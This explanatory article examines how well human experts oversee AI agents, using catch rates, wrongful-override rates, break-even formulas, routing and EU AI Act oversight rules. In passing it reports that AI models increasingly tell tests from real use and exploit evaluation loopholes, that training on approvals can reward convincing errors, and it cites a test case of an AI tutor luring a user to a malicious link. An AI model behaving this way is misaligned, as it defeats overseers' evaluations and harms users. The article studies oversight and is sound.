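The study describes the pressure on reviewers, but neither account of it reports how many consultants gave up a correct recommendation. In a critical comment, Stephen Downes points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it didn't, readers can't tell whether the model's defence was stubborn or reasonable. A better test would use questions with known answers and compare the model's replies when it is right with its replies when it is wrong. If the replies look alike, reviewers can't treat a confident defence as evidence that the model is right.

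The evidence on whether questioning an AI helps is mixed. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, questioning exposed contradictions in GPT-3.5's answers. But in their reanalysis of an earlier experiment on factual questions, participants who ended up right had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Long conversations may not have caused the errors, since people probably ask more about questions they find hard.

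### Why did the experts in *DeepFact* still improve?

The experts in Huang and colleagues' study saw both a verdict and a rationale, and their accuracy rose from 61% to 80%. In the DeepMind experiment, the same combination did the most harm when the AI was wrong. These two findings differ less than they appear to. The next table splits the results for Huang's experts and for the physicians in the dermatology study in the same way as the results for lay raters.

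| Study | Participants | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Lay raters | 71% → 86% | 62% → 45% |
| Han and colleagues | Lay raters | 66% → 81% | 64% → 47% |
| Huang and colleagues | PhD students | 62% → 92% | 59% → 49% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians | 73% → 90% | 52% → 34% |

For the lay raters, the arrows compare separate groups without and with the AI's verdict and reasons. For the experts, they compare the same people before and after seeing them. In all four studies, people became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The experts in *DeepFact* improved overall because they gained 31 points on the 104 items the agent got right and lost 10 points, or only four items, on the 39 it got wrong.

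The first *DeepFact* agent was right on 73% of the items, almost exactly the break-even point calculated from the lay raters' results, so those results give no reason to think that hiding its verdict would have changed the experts' overall accuracy much. Hiding the verdict might have helped the experts catch more of the agent's errors, but none of these studies showed specialists only the quotations.

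Expertise is the most obvious explanation for why the *DeepFact* experts gained more and lost less than the lay raters. The freelancers in the confirmation-bias study mostly answered questions outside their knowledge, and Recchia and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to expert judges. But the physicians were experts too, and they lost 18 points when the AI was wrong. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, researchers could give the same claims and rationales to specialists and to people from a neighbouring field.

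A prior answer is not enough by itself, since people in the headline and confirmation-bias studies also answered first. The *DeepFact* experts had also written a reason for each label. Unlike a position on a slider, a reason gives an expert something specific to compare with the agent's rationale. Researchers could test whether writing a reason makes a difference by asking a random half of the experts for only an answer and the other half for an answer with a reason.

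Access to sources was not enough either. The DeepMind raters could search the web, and the freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each question. The outcome may depend on whether a source can settle the dispute. A reader who finds the original figure can reject a planted error at once, but someone who finds several relevant rules for a legal question may still not know which one applies. Researchers could test this by marking in advance which items a single passage could settle, then checking whether wrong verdicts do less harm on those items.

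Money looks like the weakest explanation. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. On sentences the AI got wrong, these raters were right 67% of the time without help, but only about 40% of the time, as estimated by the paper's statistical model, when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The ED2D participants could also earn bonuses. The second wave of freelancers received an extra $15 for most of their correct answers but did no better than GPT-4 alone. The hidden tests that decided the *DeepFact* experts' pay may encourage more care than an optional bonus does.

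Experts could also see the quotations first, record a judgement and only then see the verdict. That would show how much the evidence changes their answers and how much the verdict adds. Researchers would need about 105 wrong verdicts per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 64% to 45%, the difference between the DeepMind displays. With an agent as accurate as the first one in *DeepFact*, that means about 380 known-answer items per display, and more if answers from the same expert tend to be alike.

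## Does the expert add anything to the AI alone?

An organisation that already has a fact-checking agent could accept its verdicts without review. In *DeepFact*, doing so with the first agent would have given 72.7% accuracy. The experts' audit raised accuracy to 80.4%, a gain of 7.7 percentage points.

The experts' final answers were right on 19 items that the agent got wrong, and wrong on eight that it got right. If these two outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain over the agent is about 1 to 15 points, and it widens to about −3 to 19 if answers from the same expert are slightly correlated (0.05). The experts probably improved on the agent, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence that they improved on their own first answers.

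The 46 physicians who used CORA, the dermatology agent, did worse than CORA itself. CORA answered 644 of the 736 questions correctly (87.5%), and the physicians' final answers were correct on 608 (82.6%). The physicians were right on 31 questions that CORA got wrong, and wrong on 67 that it got right. This comparison may depend on very few questions, because CORA's 92 wrong answers average exactly two per physician. If all the physicians had the same 16 questions, CORA missed only two of them.

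### The break-even point

Even careful reviewers can lower accuracy if the agent gives them few errors to catch and many correct verdicts to spoil. Let *a* be the agent's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. The experts rescue a share (1 − *a*)*c* of all items and spoil a share *aw*, so review raises accuracy only if:

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *w*)

In *DeepFact*, *c* was 49% and *w* was 8%, which puts the break-even point at about 86%. The first agent was well below that. For the physicians using CORA, *c* was 34% and *w* was 10%, so the break-even point was about 76%, and CORA was well above it.

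The next table applies the *DeepFact* rates to 1,000 claims checked by agents of different accuracy.

| | 70% accurate | 86% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 300 | 140 | 50 |
| Rescued by experts | 146 | 68 | 24 |
| Spoiled by experts | 54 | 66 | 73 |
| Correct after review | 792 | 862 | 901 |

With the 95% accurate agent, expert review lowers accuracy to about 90%. Even if experts caught all 50 errors, accuracy would still fall because they would also overturn 73 correct verdicts. If they still caught only about half of the errors, they would have to cut their wrongful override rate from 8% to below 3% to match the agent alone.

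The 86% is a rough figure, with a 95% interval of about 75% to 93% even if we treat the items as independent. The two rates would probably also change with the agent. A more accurate agent may give clearer rationales, which would reduce wrongful overrides. Experts who learned that it was right 95% of the time might accept its verdicts more readily, which would reduce both wrongful overrides and catches. Its remaining errors might also be subtler. Huang and colleagues published no transition table for their two stronger agents, so we can't see how the rates changed. An organisation that upgrades its agent should therefore measure both rates again before assuming that review still helps.

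### How much better could the experts have done?

A perfect chooser, who settled every disagreement between expert and agent correctly, would have scored 88.8% in the first round, compared with 72.7% for the agent alone. Most of that gain reflects the chooser's hindsight rather than the experts' knowledge. A coin flip would also be right on about half of the agent's 39 errors, so a perfect chooser between the agent and a coin would score about 86%.

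Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a fairer standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine a rational decision-maker who does not know the right answer but knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each kind of case, and follows whichever is more likely to be right. This decision-maker's expected score is the *rational benchmark*. The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better. If the person's answers were coin flips, the benchmark would be no higher than the baseline, because the decision-maker would never have a reason to choose the coin over a reasonably accurate AI.

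People can fall short of the benchmark because they follow the AI too often or too seldom, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participants did:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the actual rate of following) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the actual rate of following − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

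Calculating the rational benchmark properly requires many similar cases, to learn who tends to be right in each kind. Guo and colleagues' main results instead use a perfect chooser as an upper limit. They checked these results by grouping similar cases and testing the chooser's rules on held-out data, and their conclusions did not change. The published counts from *DeepFact* and the CORA study are only enough to calculate the upper limit.

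| Correct answers | *DeepFact* experts | Physicians with CORA |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 104 (72.7%) | 644 (87.5%) |
| Actual final answers | 115 (80.4%) | 608 (82.6%) |
| Perfect chooser who switches as often as they did | 123 (86.0%) | 648 (88.0%) |
| Perfect chooser | 127 (88.8%) | 692 (94.0%) |

The *DeepFact* experts lost four items by switching too rarely and eight by switching on the wrong ones. The physicians lost 44 answers by switching too rarely and 40 by choosing poorly when to switch, including six needless reversals. Even with perfect judgement, physicians who switched that rarely would barely have beaten CORA.

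The distinction matters because the remedies differ. People who follow an AI too rarely may only need to know how accurate it is, but those who follow it in the wrong cases need help recognising when it is likely to fail. A general warning to be more sceptical won't help them do that.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online workers answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. The workers and the AI did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the workers relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that the workers followed the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it.

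In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, online workers tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the workers that even the ideal chooser gained little from their opinions. An experiment like this can show whether people defer to an AI, but it gives them almost no chance to improve on the AI's performance.

### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

A reviewer can rescue an item only by knowing or finding out something that the AI missed. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this with two quantities:

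benefit of seeing the AI's answer = value of what it adds to the person's knowledge − cost of using it badly

If someone combines information perfectly, the second term is zero and an extra opinion cannot hurt on average. Amin and colleagues instead assume *correlation neglect*, in which people treat the AI's answer as new evidence even when it draws on facts they have already considered.

Suppose a disease affects one patient in 100, and a doctor sees a test result that multiplies the odds of disease by 15. The probability of disease is now about 13%. An AI then reports evidence of the same strength. If the AI used different evidence, the probability rises to about 69%. If it read the same test result, the probability stays at about 13%, but a doctor who counts the result twice will estimate 69% and may treat a patient who is probably healthy.

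In the model, the effect of showing people the AI's answer depends on how much of the AI's information they already have. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps them. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse because they count the shared evidence twice, and only a stronger AI adds enough to make up for this. If the overlap is large, showing people the AI's answer is never the best choice, and the organisation should let them decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

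In all three cases, AI alone eventually does best if people never learn to use it better. This mathematical result depends on that assumption, but it agrees with the break-even calculation above.

Researchers can directly measure how much the expert's errors overlap with the AI's. The *DeepFact* experts were initially right on 59% of the items that the agent got wrong, and the physicians on 52% of the questions that CORA got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much more overlap between lay people's errors and an AI's. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. More than 420 people recruited through Prolific answered them, as did OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers set aside one source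 that the AI answered almost perfectly and tested their methods on 952 of the remaining questions.

The AI was right on 68.9% of these questions and the majority of human raters on 49.9%. The human majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. That is about 29% of the AI's errors, whereas we would expect 50% if the two made unrelated mistakes. Part of the overlap may arise because the study let participants use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

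The participants had no specialist training, and Xu and colleagues warn that results with experts could be very different, especially on the science questions. For lay raters, though, the low figure limits what any method of combining answers could achieve. A method that always picked a correct answer when one was available would have scored about 78%.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

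An organisation can reduce the risk of people overturning correct AI verdicts by accepting the AI's answer when its confidence is high and having people decide the rest. At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues had lay raters decide the 280 low-confidence sentences and kept the AI's verdict for the other 1,638.

| Who or what decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% |
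| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its quotations on doubtful sentences | 91.3% |

The method worked because the AI's confidence was informative. On the doubtful sentences, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The raters also could not overrule the AI on the sentences where it was usually right.

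The 91.3% is somewhat inflated. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold from the same data they used to measure accuracy, although the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds. They also took a majority vote of several raters per sentence. Single raters who saw the quotations averaged 75.1% on the doubtful sentences, compared with 84.5% for the majority, so with one rater per sentence the combined accuracy would have been about 89.8%. The quotations may also account for less of the improvement than the table suggests, because the combination later reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help.

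Routing also leaves every confident error uncorrected. The AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences, so people never saw the other 125 or so, which were more than half of the total.

Xu and colleagues tried several versions of the method on their wider range of tasks, with thresholds chosen on separate data. The best version raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952. They estimated that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no benefit.

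The 8.9% figure explains part of this failure. The rest is that, on the conversations that might involve deception, confidence was no better than chance at separating the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, so no threshold could have helped.

The type of question may be a better guide. In one set of factual questions, all 12 that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only a single search, such as finding an actor's oldest film. The AI did better on questions that required several linked facts. Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and in only a few questions, so it needs testing on new ones before anyone uses it to assign work.

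They also tried two kinds of help on questions where the AI had low confidence. The first showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| 122 low-confidence questions | People alone | With the AI's top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's main answer wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

People who saw the AI's suggestions did about as well as the AI alone, which scored 37.7% on these questions. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17 points where the AI was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, and only the first gain was significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, and participants adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. But they were no less accurate on those questions than people without help, and the difference between the two gains could also be due to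 chance.

In the second kind of help, the AI divided each question into smaller tasks, gave people the ones it was unsure about, and then combined the answers. This seemed to help with factual questions that had several steps, but it failed on all 17 conversations that might involve deception. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The AI split the problem into ten questions about topics such as weeds and groundcover, but none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person who sees only the tasks an AI selects can miss a problem that the AI has not recognised.

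### Letting a second person break the tie

Showing experts an AI's verdict gives them a difficult job, because they have to judge whether the AI is right about a question they have already answered differently. Berger and colleagues propose avoiding this with a *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A person and the AI answer independently.
2. If they agree, that answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing the AI's verdict, and the majority wins.

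They compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in the ten datasets described earlier. No one used the tree itself; the researchers simulated it by pairing people who had answered the same cases without AI. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The improvement came entirely from cases where the AI was right. In a disagreement, the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people who received its advice. But the second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people. Overall, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Its average accuracy was still higher because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An organisation that mainly wants people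 to catch the AI's errors would do better with advice, at least in these datasets.

The tree does not always beat AI alone. Where advised people did worse than the AI, the tree narrowed the gap, and where they did better, it increased their lead. If everyone's mistakes are unrelated and each person is right with probability *h* on a yes-or-no question, the tree's accuracy is:

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

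The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, two people outvote a wrong AI, and in the third, the second person and the AI outvote a wrong first person. Rearranging shows that the tree beats the AI alone only if:

*a* < *h*² / [*h*² + (1 − *h*)²]

People who are right 70% of the time can improve on an AI that is up to about 84% accurate, and people who are right 80% of the time can improve on one that is up to about 94% accurate.

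The *DeepFact* experts were right only 61% of the time alone, so the tree would have scored about 72% with the first agent. That is slightly below the agent's own 72.7% and well below the 80.4% that the experts reached by reading its rationales. They were poor at checking claims from scratch but good at judging a disagreement, and the tree uses only the first of these abilities. For the physicians, the formula gives about 86%, which is better than the 83% they achieved with CORA's advice but still slightly below CORA alone. (This is only a rough guide, since their questions had more than two possible answers.)

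The tree also requires more work, because 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person. Part of the tree's advantage may come from that extra opinion, so a fairer test would also give the advised expert a colleague to consult in the same share of cases.

The tree's results depend heavily on who breaks the tie. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, the weakest third scored 17 points higher in the tree than with AI advice when someone from the strongest third broke the tie, but about a point lower when someone from the weakest third did. A hospital could therefore have trainees make the first assessment and call in a senior doctor only when a trainee and the AI disagree.

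### Is the gain worth the cost?

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that teams of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, according to Jain and colleagues. Teams were more likely to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, or when the AI did only part of the task. The results above mostly fit this pattern. The physicians were less accurate than CORA and did not improve on it, and routing worked at Google DeepMind by finding sentences on which people were better than the AI. The *DeepFact* experts are an exception, because they seem to have improved on an agent more accurate than they were.

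In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object that researchers usually treat complementarity as a yes-or-no result. Any margin is enough, so the 0.4-point gain from routing counts as much as the 7.7-point gain in *DeepFact*. A team can also count as complementary when its accuracy is poor, or when its overall gain hides losses for some groups of people. Ferrario and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the gain and the time and effort it took.

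That calculation can be done roughly for *DeepFact*. The project used 400 hours of expert time on the benchmark's 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. About 22 of those minutes went on the unaided answers and the first audit, which would cost around $11 at the outside experts' average pay, compared with about $0.62 per claim for the first agent. If the experts' 7.7-point gain over the agent held across all the claims, each additional correct answer would cost about $140. That could be worth paying for a claim that determines a patient's treatment, but not for a background sentence in a report.

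## When does a transition table show that oversight works?

In the first audit round, the experts in *DeepFact* caught 49% of the agent's errors and wrongly overrode 8% of its correct verdicts. An organisation that hired similar experts to review the same agent might expect similar results in daily work. That expectation rests on four assumptions:

1. The agent makes the same kinds of error in use as it did in the study.
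2. Reviewers have as much time for each verdict.
3. Reviewers have as much reason to look for errors.
4. The study's reference answers were right, and real items have answers that are just as clear.

The *DeepFact* items were mostly planted errors, so the mix of error types may differ from that in real use. Raters in *EduPanel* caught a similar share of planted errors overall, but caught large ones about twice as often as small ones. If a study reports a catch rate for each type of error, an organisation can weight those rates by how often each type occurs in its own work. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong figures and 30% of misread sources. A study with equal numbers of each would report a catch rate of 55%. In an organisation where nine errors in ten are misread sources, the same reviewers would catch only 35%.

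The workload may differ even more. The *DeepFact* experts spent about 22 minutes per claim on their own answer and the first audit. Someone who reviews 100 verdicts in a 7.5-hour day has 4.5 minutes for each. The experts also had to pass hidden tests to earn full pay, whereas an employee whose manager counts finished reviews has a reason to approve quickly.

The fourth assumption limits what any transition table can cover. Some real claims, unlike known-answer items, have no settled answer, so nobody can say whether a reviewer "caught" an error in them. A good catch rate on settled items is therefore no evidence about disputed ones.

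### Why people check less as the AI improves

Reviewers may also check less carefully when errors are rare. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The worker decides how much effort to put into checking by weighing its benefit against its cost:

payoff from checking = (AI's error rate) × (share of errors found) × (value of correcting an error) − (cost of checking)

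The error rate multiplies the whole benefit, so a better AI makes checking less worthwhile. One of the formulas that the paper suggests for error detection shows how strong this effect can be. In that formula, each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the last. If each minute also costs the same, the worker does best by finding this share of the errors:

share found = 1 − 1 / (*K* × AI's error rate)

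*K* is larger when the worker is better at spotting errors, when correcting an error is worth more, or when checking takes less effort. When the formula gives zero or less, the worker does not check. The table uses a *K* of 20.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors found | Errors missed per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 50 |
| 10% | 50% | 50 |
| 5% | 0% | 50 |
| 2% | 0% | 20 |

As the AI improves from 70% to 95% accuracy, the number of missed errors does not fall, because the worker checks less at the same pace. Other formulas would give different numbers, but the incentive to check would still weaken.

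The worker in this model is rational and has no automation bias. The problem is that the worker usually has less at stake than the organisation. In the paper's main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the organisation and 14 to the worker. If correcting an error became twice as valuable to the worker in the table, *K* would double and missed errors would fall from 50 to 25.

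Behaviour can also change abruptly, because in the model a worker does best by handing over either every task or none. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore move someone from doing all the work themselves to approving everything the AI produces without checking it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi show that workers who are poor at checking can become less valuable to the institution than they were before it introduced the AI.

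The model assumes that workers know how often the AI fails and never reject a correct answer. Real reviewers have to estimate the error rate from the errors they notice, so those who miss many errors may conclude there are few to find. It would take data to establish whether reviewers cut back on checking as sharply as the table suggests. But the first *DeepFact* agent was wrong on 27% of the known-answer items, and a catch rate measured with such an agent could greatly overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch with a successor that is wrong on 5%.

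### Two systems with the same override rate

Many organisations have no transition table, only a log of how often reviewers approve or override the AI. The two imaginary systems below have equally accurate agents, and reviewers override 5% of the verdicts in each.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong verdicts | 100 | 100 |
| Verdicts overridden | 100 | 100 |
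| Wrong verdicts overridden | 90 | 5 |
| Correct verdicts overridden | 10 | 95 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 5% |
| Wrongful override rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Accuracy after review | 99% | 90.5% |

The reviewers of System X catch nearly all the errors. Those of System Y would do equally well by rejecting one verdict in 20 at random, and they leave the results worse than the agent's own 95%. The logs of the two systems look the same because the override rate mixes good and bad overrides:

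override rate = (1 − agent's accuracy) × (catch rate) + (agent's accuracy) × (wrongful override rate)

A log contains the number on the left but none of the three on the right. Trends are just as ambiguous. If the override rate falls from 10% to 5% after an update, the agent may have improved, the reviewers may have become less careful, or both.

An override rate can sometimes show that oversight is failing. Reviewers catch an error only by overriding a verdict, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the agent's error rate. If a separate test shows that the agent is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers override only 5% of its verdicts, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. No override rate can show that oversight is working, because the overridden verdicts might all have been correct.

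### Collecting better evidence in use

An organisation can recover some of the missing information by hiding the agent's verdict on a random sample of items, perhaps one in 20, until the reviewer has answered. This provides the first digit of the transition and shows how often reviewers change their minds. Once the right answers are known, it also shows whether reviewers' unaided accuracy is declining. Software should choose the sample, because reviewers might pick the easy items.

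Hidden test items with known answers supply the other two digits. An organisation would need about 100 items that the agent gets wrong before an update, and 100 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 75%. It also has to remove the test items before anyone acts on them.

The tests may also make reviewers more careful. The worker in the table above does not check an AI with a 5% error rate. If hidden tests with wrong verdicts make up another 5% of the work, almost one verdict in ten is wrong. If the worker also loses as much by missing a test as by missing a real error, then by the same formula the worker would find about half of the errors.

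Neither method can replace rechecking real cases in which the expert and the agent agreed. After the first audit round in *DeepFact*, 28 final answers were wrong, and 20 of those matched the agent's verdict. Rechecking only the overrides would have found only the other eight. Errors that the expert and the agent share never become disputes, so the only way to find them is to sample the cases in which they agreed.

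Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 verdicts, approving 9,500 and overriding 500. Other experts later recheck all the overrides and find that 400 were justified. They also recheck 300 randomly chosen approvals and find six errors, or 2%. That implies about 190 missed errors among the 9,500 approvals, so reviewers caught 400 of about 590 errors, a catch rate of about 68%. The agent's accuracy is about 94%, and the wrongful override rate is about 1%.

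The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only those six errors. The 95% interval for the share of wrong approvals is 0.9% to 4.3%, which allows a catch rate from about 50% to 82%. Rechecking 1,200 approvals and finding the same 2% wrong would narrow the catch rate's range to 59% to 76%.

The second experts should judge each case without seeing the agent's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. Even then, an expert who is wrong on 5% of items would wrongly reject about 15 of the 294 correct approvals in the smaller sample, more than twice the number of real errors. A panel with access to all the evidence should therefore settle every case that the second expert rejects. Waiting a few months can also help, because a biopsy or a failed replication may have resolved the question by then. These checks would still miss mistakes that the whole profession makes.

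The organisation should calculate these rates separately for each version of the agent and each type of item. An average over a year could hide a sharp fall after an update.

### When the remaining errors are the convincing ones

All these rates are averages over the errors that an agent made. They will be too optimistic if the agent's later errors are more convincing. Training an agent on reviewers' approvals can unintentionally cause this, because it rewards wrong verdicts that reviewers believe as well as correct verdicts.

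Suppose an agent makes 50 crude errors and 50 convincing ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the crude errors and 20% of the convincing ones. The overall catch rate is 55%, and 45 errors get through. If an update removes 40 of the crude errors, the catch rate drops to 32%, but the number of errors that get through also drops, to 41. A falling catch rate is therefore not always bad. But if the same update also adds 20 convincing errors, 57 get through, even though the agent makes 80 errors instead of 100.

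The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology agent, had a misled rate of 35% overall, but 65% when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer. If the citations were what persuaded them, and every wrong answer had come with one they thought supported it, the overall misled rate would have been close to 65%.

To look for the worst case, researchers could run an agent many times on questions it tends to get wrong, have one group of experts pick the most convincing wrong rationale for each question, and test how often a second group catches the errors. That catch rate would be a more cautious guide than the average, though a more capable agent might still produce more persuasive errors than any in the test.

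An agent might also behave differently when it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A known-answer item therefore has to look genuine to the agent as well as to the expert. Rechecking a random sample of real cases avoids this problem, because the sample is drawn after the agent has given its verdicts.

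### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as remote biometric identification (Annex III). A general fact-checking agent could fall outside both groups.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

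Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or a test for effective oversight. The reviewers of System Y can override the agent as freely as those of System X, so a log of their overrides would show that they have the required power but not that they use it well. Being aware of automation bias does not guarantee effective oversight either, since wrong verdicts still misled raters at Google DeepMind despite the warning notice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard the awareness duty is to enforce. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

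For remote biometric identification, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person caught 49% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 74%. People tend to find the same cases difficult, so the real figure would probably be lower.

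None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The duties apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

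Under the amended Act, the Commission is to issue more detailed guidelines on applying several articles, including Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which will not be binding, deal instead with which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category under the drafts.

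Technical standards could eventually specify how to test oversight, and the Act presumes that systems that meet the official standards comply with the requirements those standards cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, reports that by October 2026 only a standard on quality management had appeared and the rest were still in development. For now, organisations have to choose their own measures.

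### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to use with a given amount of human review. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and most of the team works at the company Scale AI. An organisation first sets a target for the share of cases that must end correctly. In the paper's case study, the agent's stated confidence then determines which verdicts go to a person:

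reliability = (share accepted automatically) × (accuracy on those) + (share sent to people) × (people's accuracy on those)

The researchers choose the confidence threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for reliability meets the target. The result is a *deployment profile*, which records the threshold, the reliability, the amount of human work, the cost and the assumptions behind them.

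Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to set the thresholds and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

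No clinician reviewed any of these cases. The researchers assumed that human review would be correct 90% of the time. Under that assumption, 15 of the 16 systems qualified, though one did so only by sending every case to a person. The researchers also calculated the lowest review accuracy at which each system would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

These minimums are the most useful part of the profile because an organisation can compare them with what its reviewers achieve. At Google DeepMind, individual raters who saw the AI's quotations were right on 75% of the sentences for which the AI had low confidence. If clinicians did no better, only five of the 16 systems would qualify at the same thresholds. Those raters were lay people doing a different task, so clinicians may not perform the same way. Still, 90% is a demanding assumption for cases that are sent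 to people because they were difficult for the AI.

A transition table for the cases sent to people would replace the assumption with a measurement, but it would not show errors in the cases that nobody reviews. At Sonnet 5's threshold, the published figures imply that about 16% of the automatically accepted answers were wrong, or 11% of all cases. An organisation would also have to check a sample of the automatically accepted answers.

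Two other features of READY would improve studies of expert review. Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points above the target when they chose each threshold. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds chosen this way qualified on new cases, compared with 46% without the margin. Reviewers who only just reach their target in a pilot may likewise miss it in practice. READY also requires a new test whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially, and the same should apply when the reviewers or their workload change.

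### What to report

Readers can judge whether a study applies to their own system only if the researchers publish enough detail. Related research often falls short. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Twenty had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. The survey includes a checklist that links each disclosure to the failure it would help expose. A similar list for studies of expert review would include:

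- all eight transition counts, with separate tables for true and false claims
- the number of experts, their training, how closely it matched the items, and how the researchers paid them
- the item mix, including how the researchers made the known-answer items, which types of error they contain and how often the agent was wrong
- the exact version of the agent, what the experts saw, how long they had, and whether they reviewed every verdict or only disputed ones
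- the controls, including experts who took a second look without the verdict, the agent alone, and the score from always giving the most common answer
- the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, with the counts behind them
- 95% intervals that allow for similar answers from the same expert
- for a system in use, the number of agreed cases that other experts rechecked and the number of errors they found
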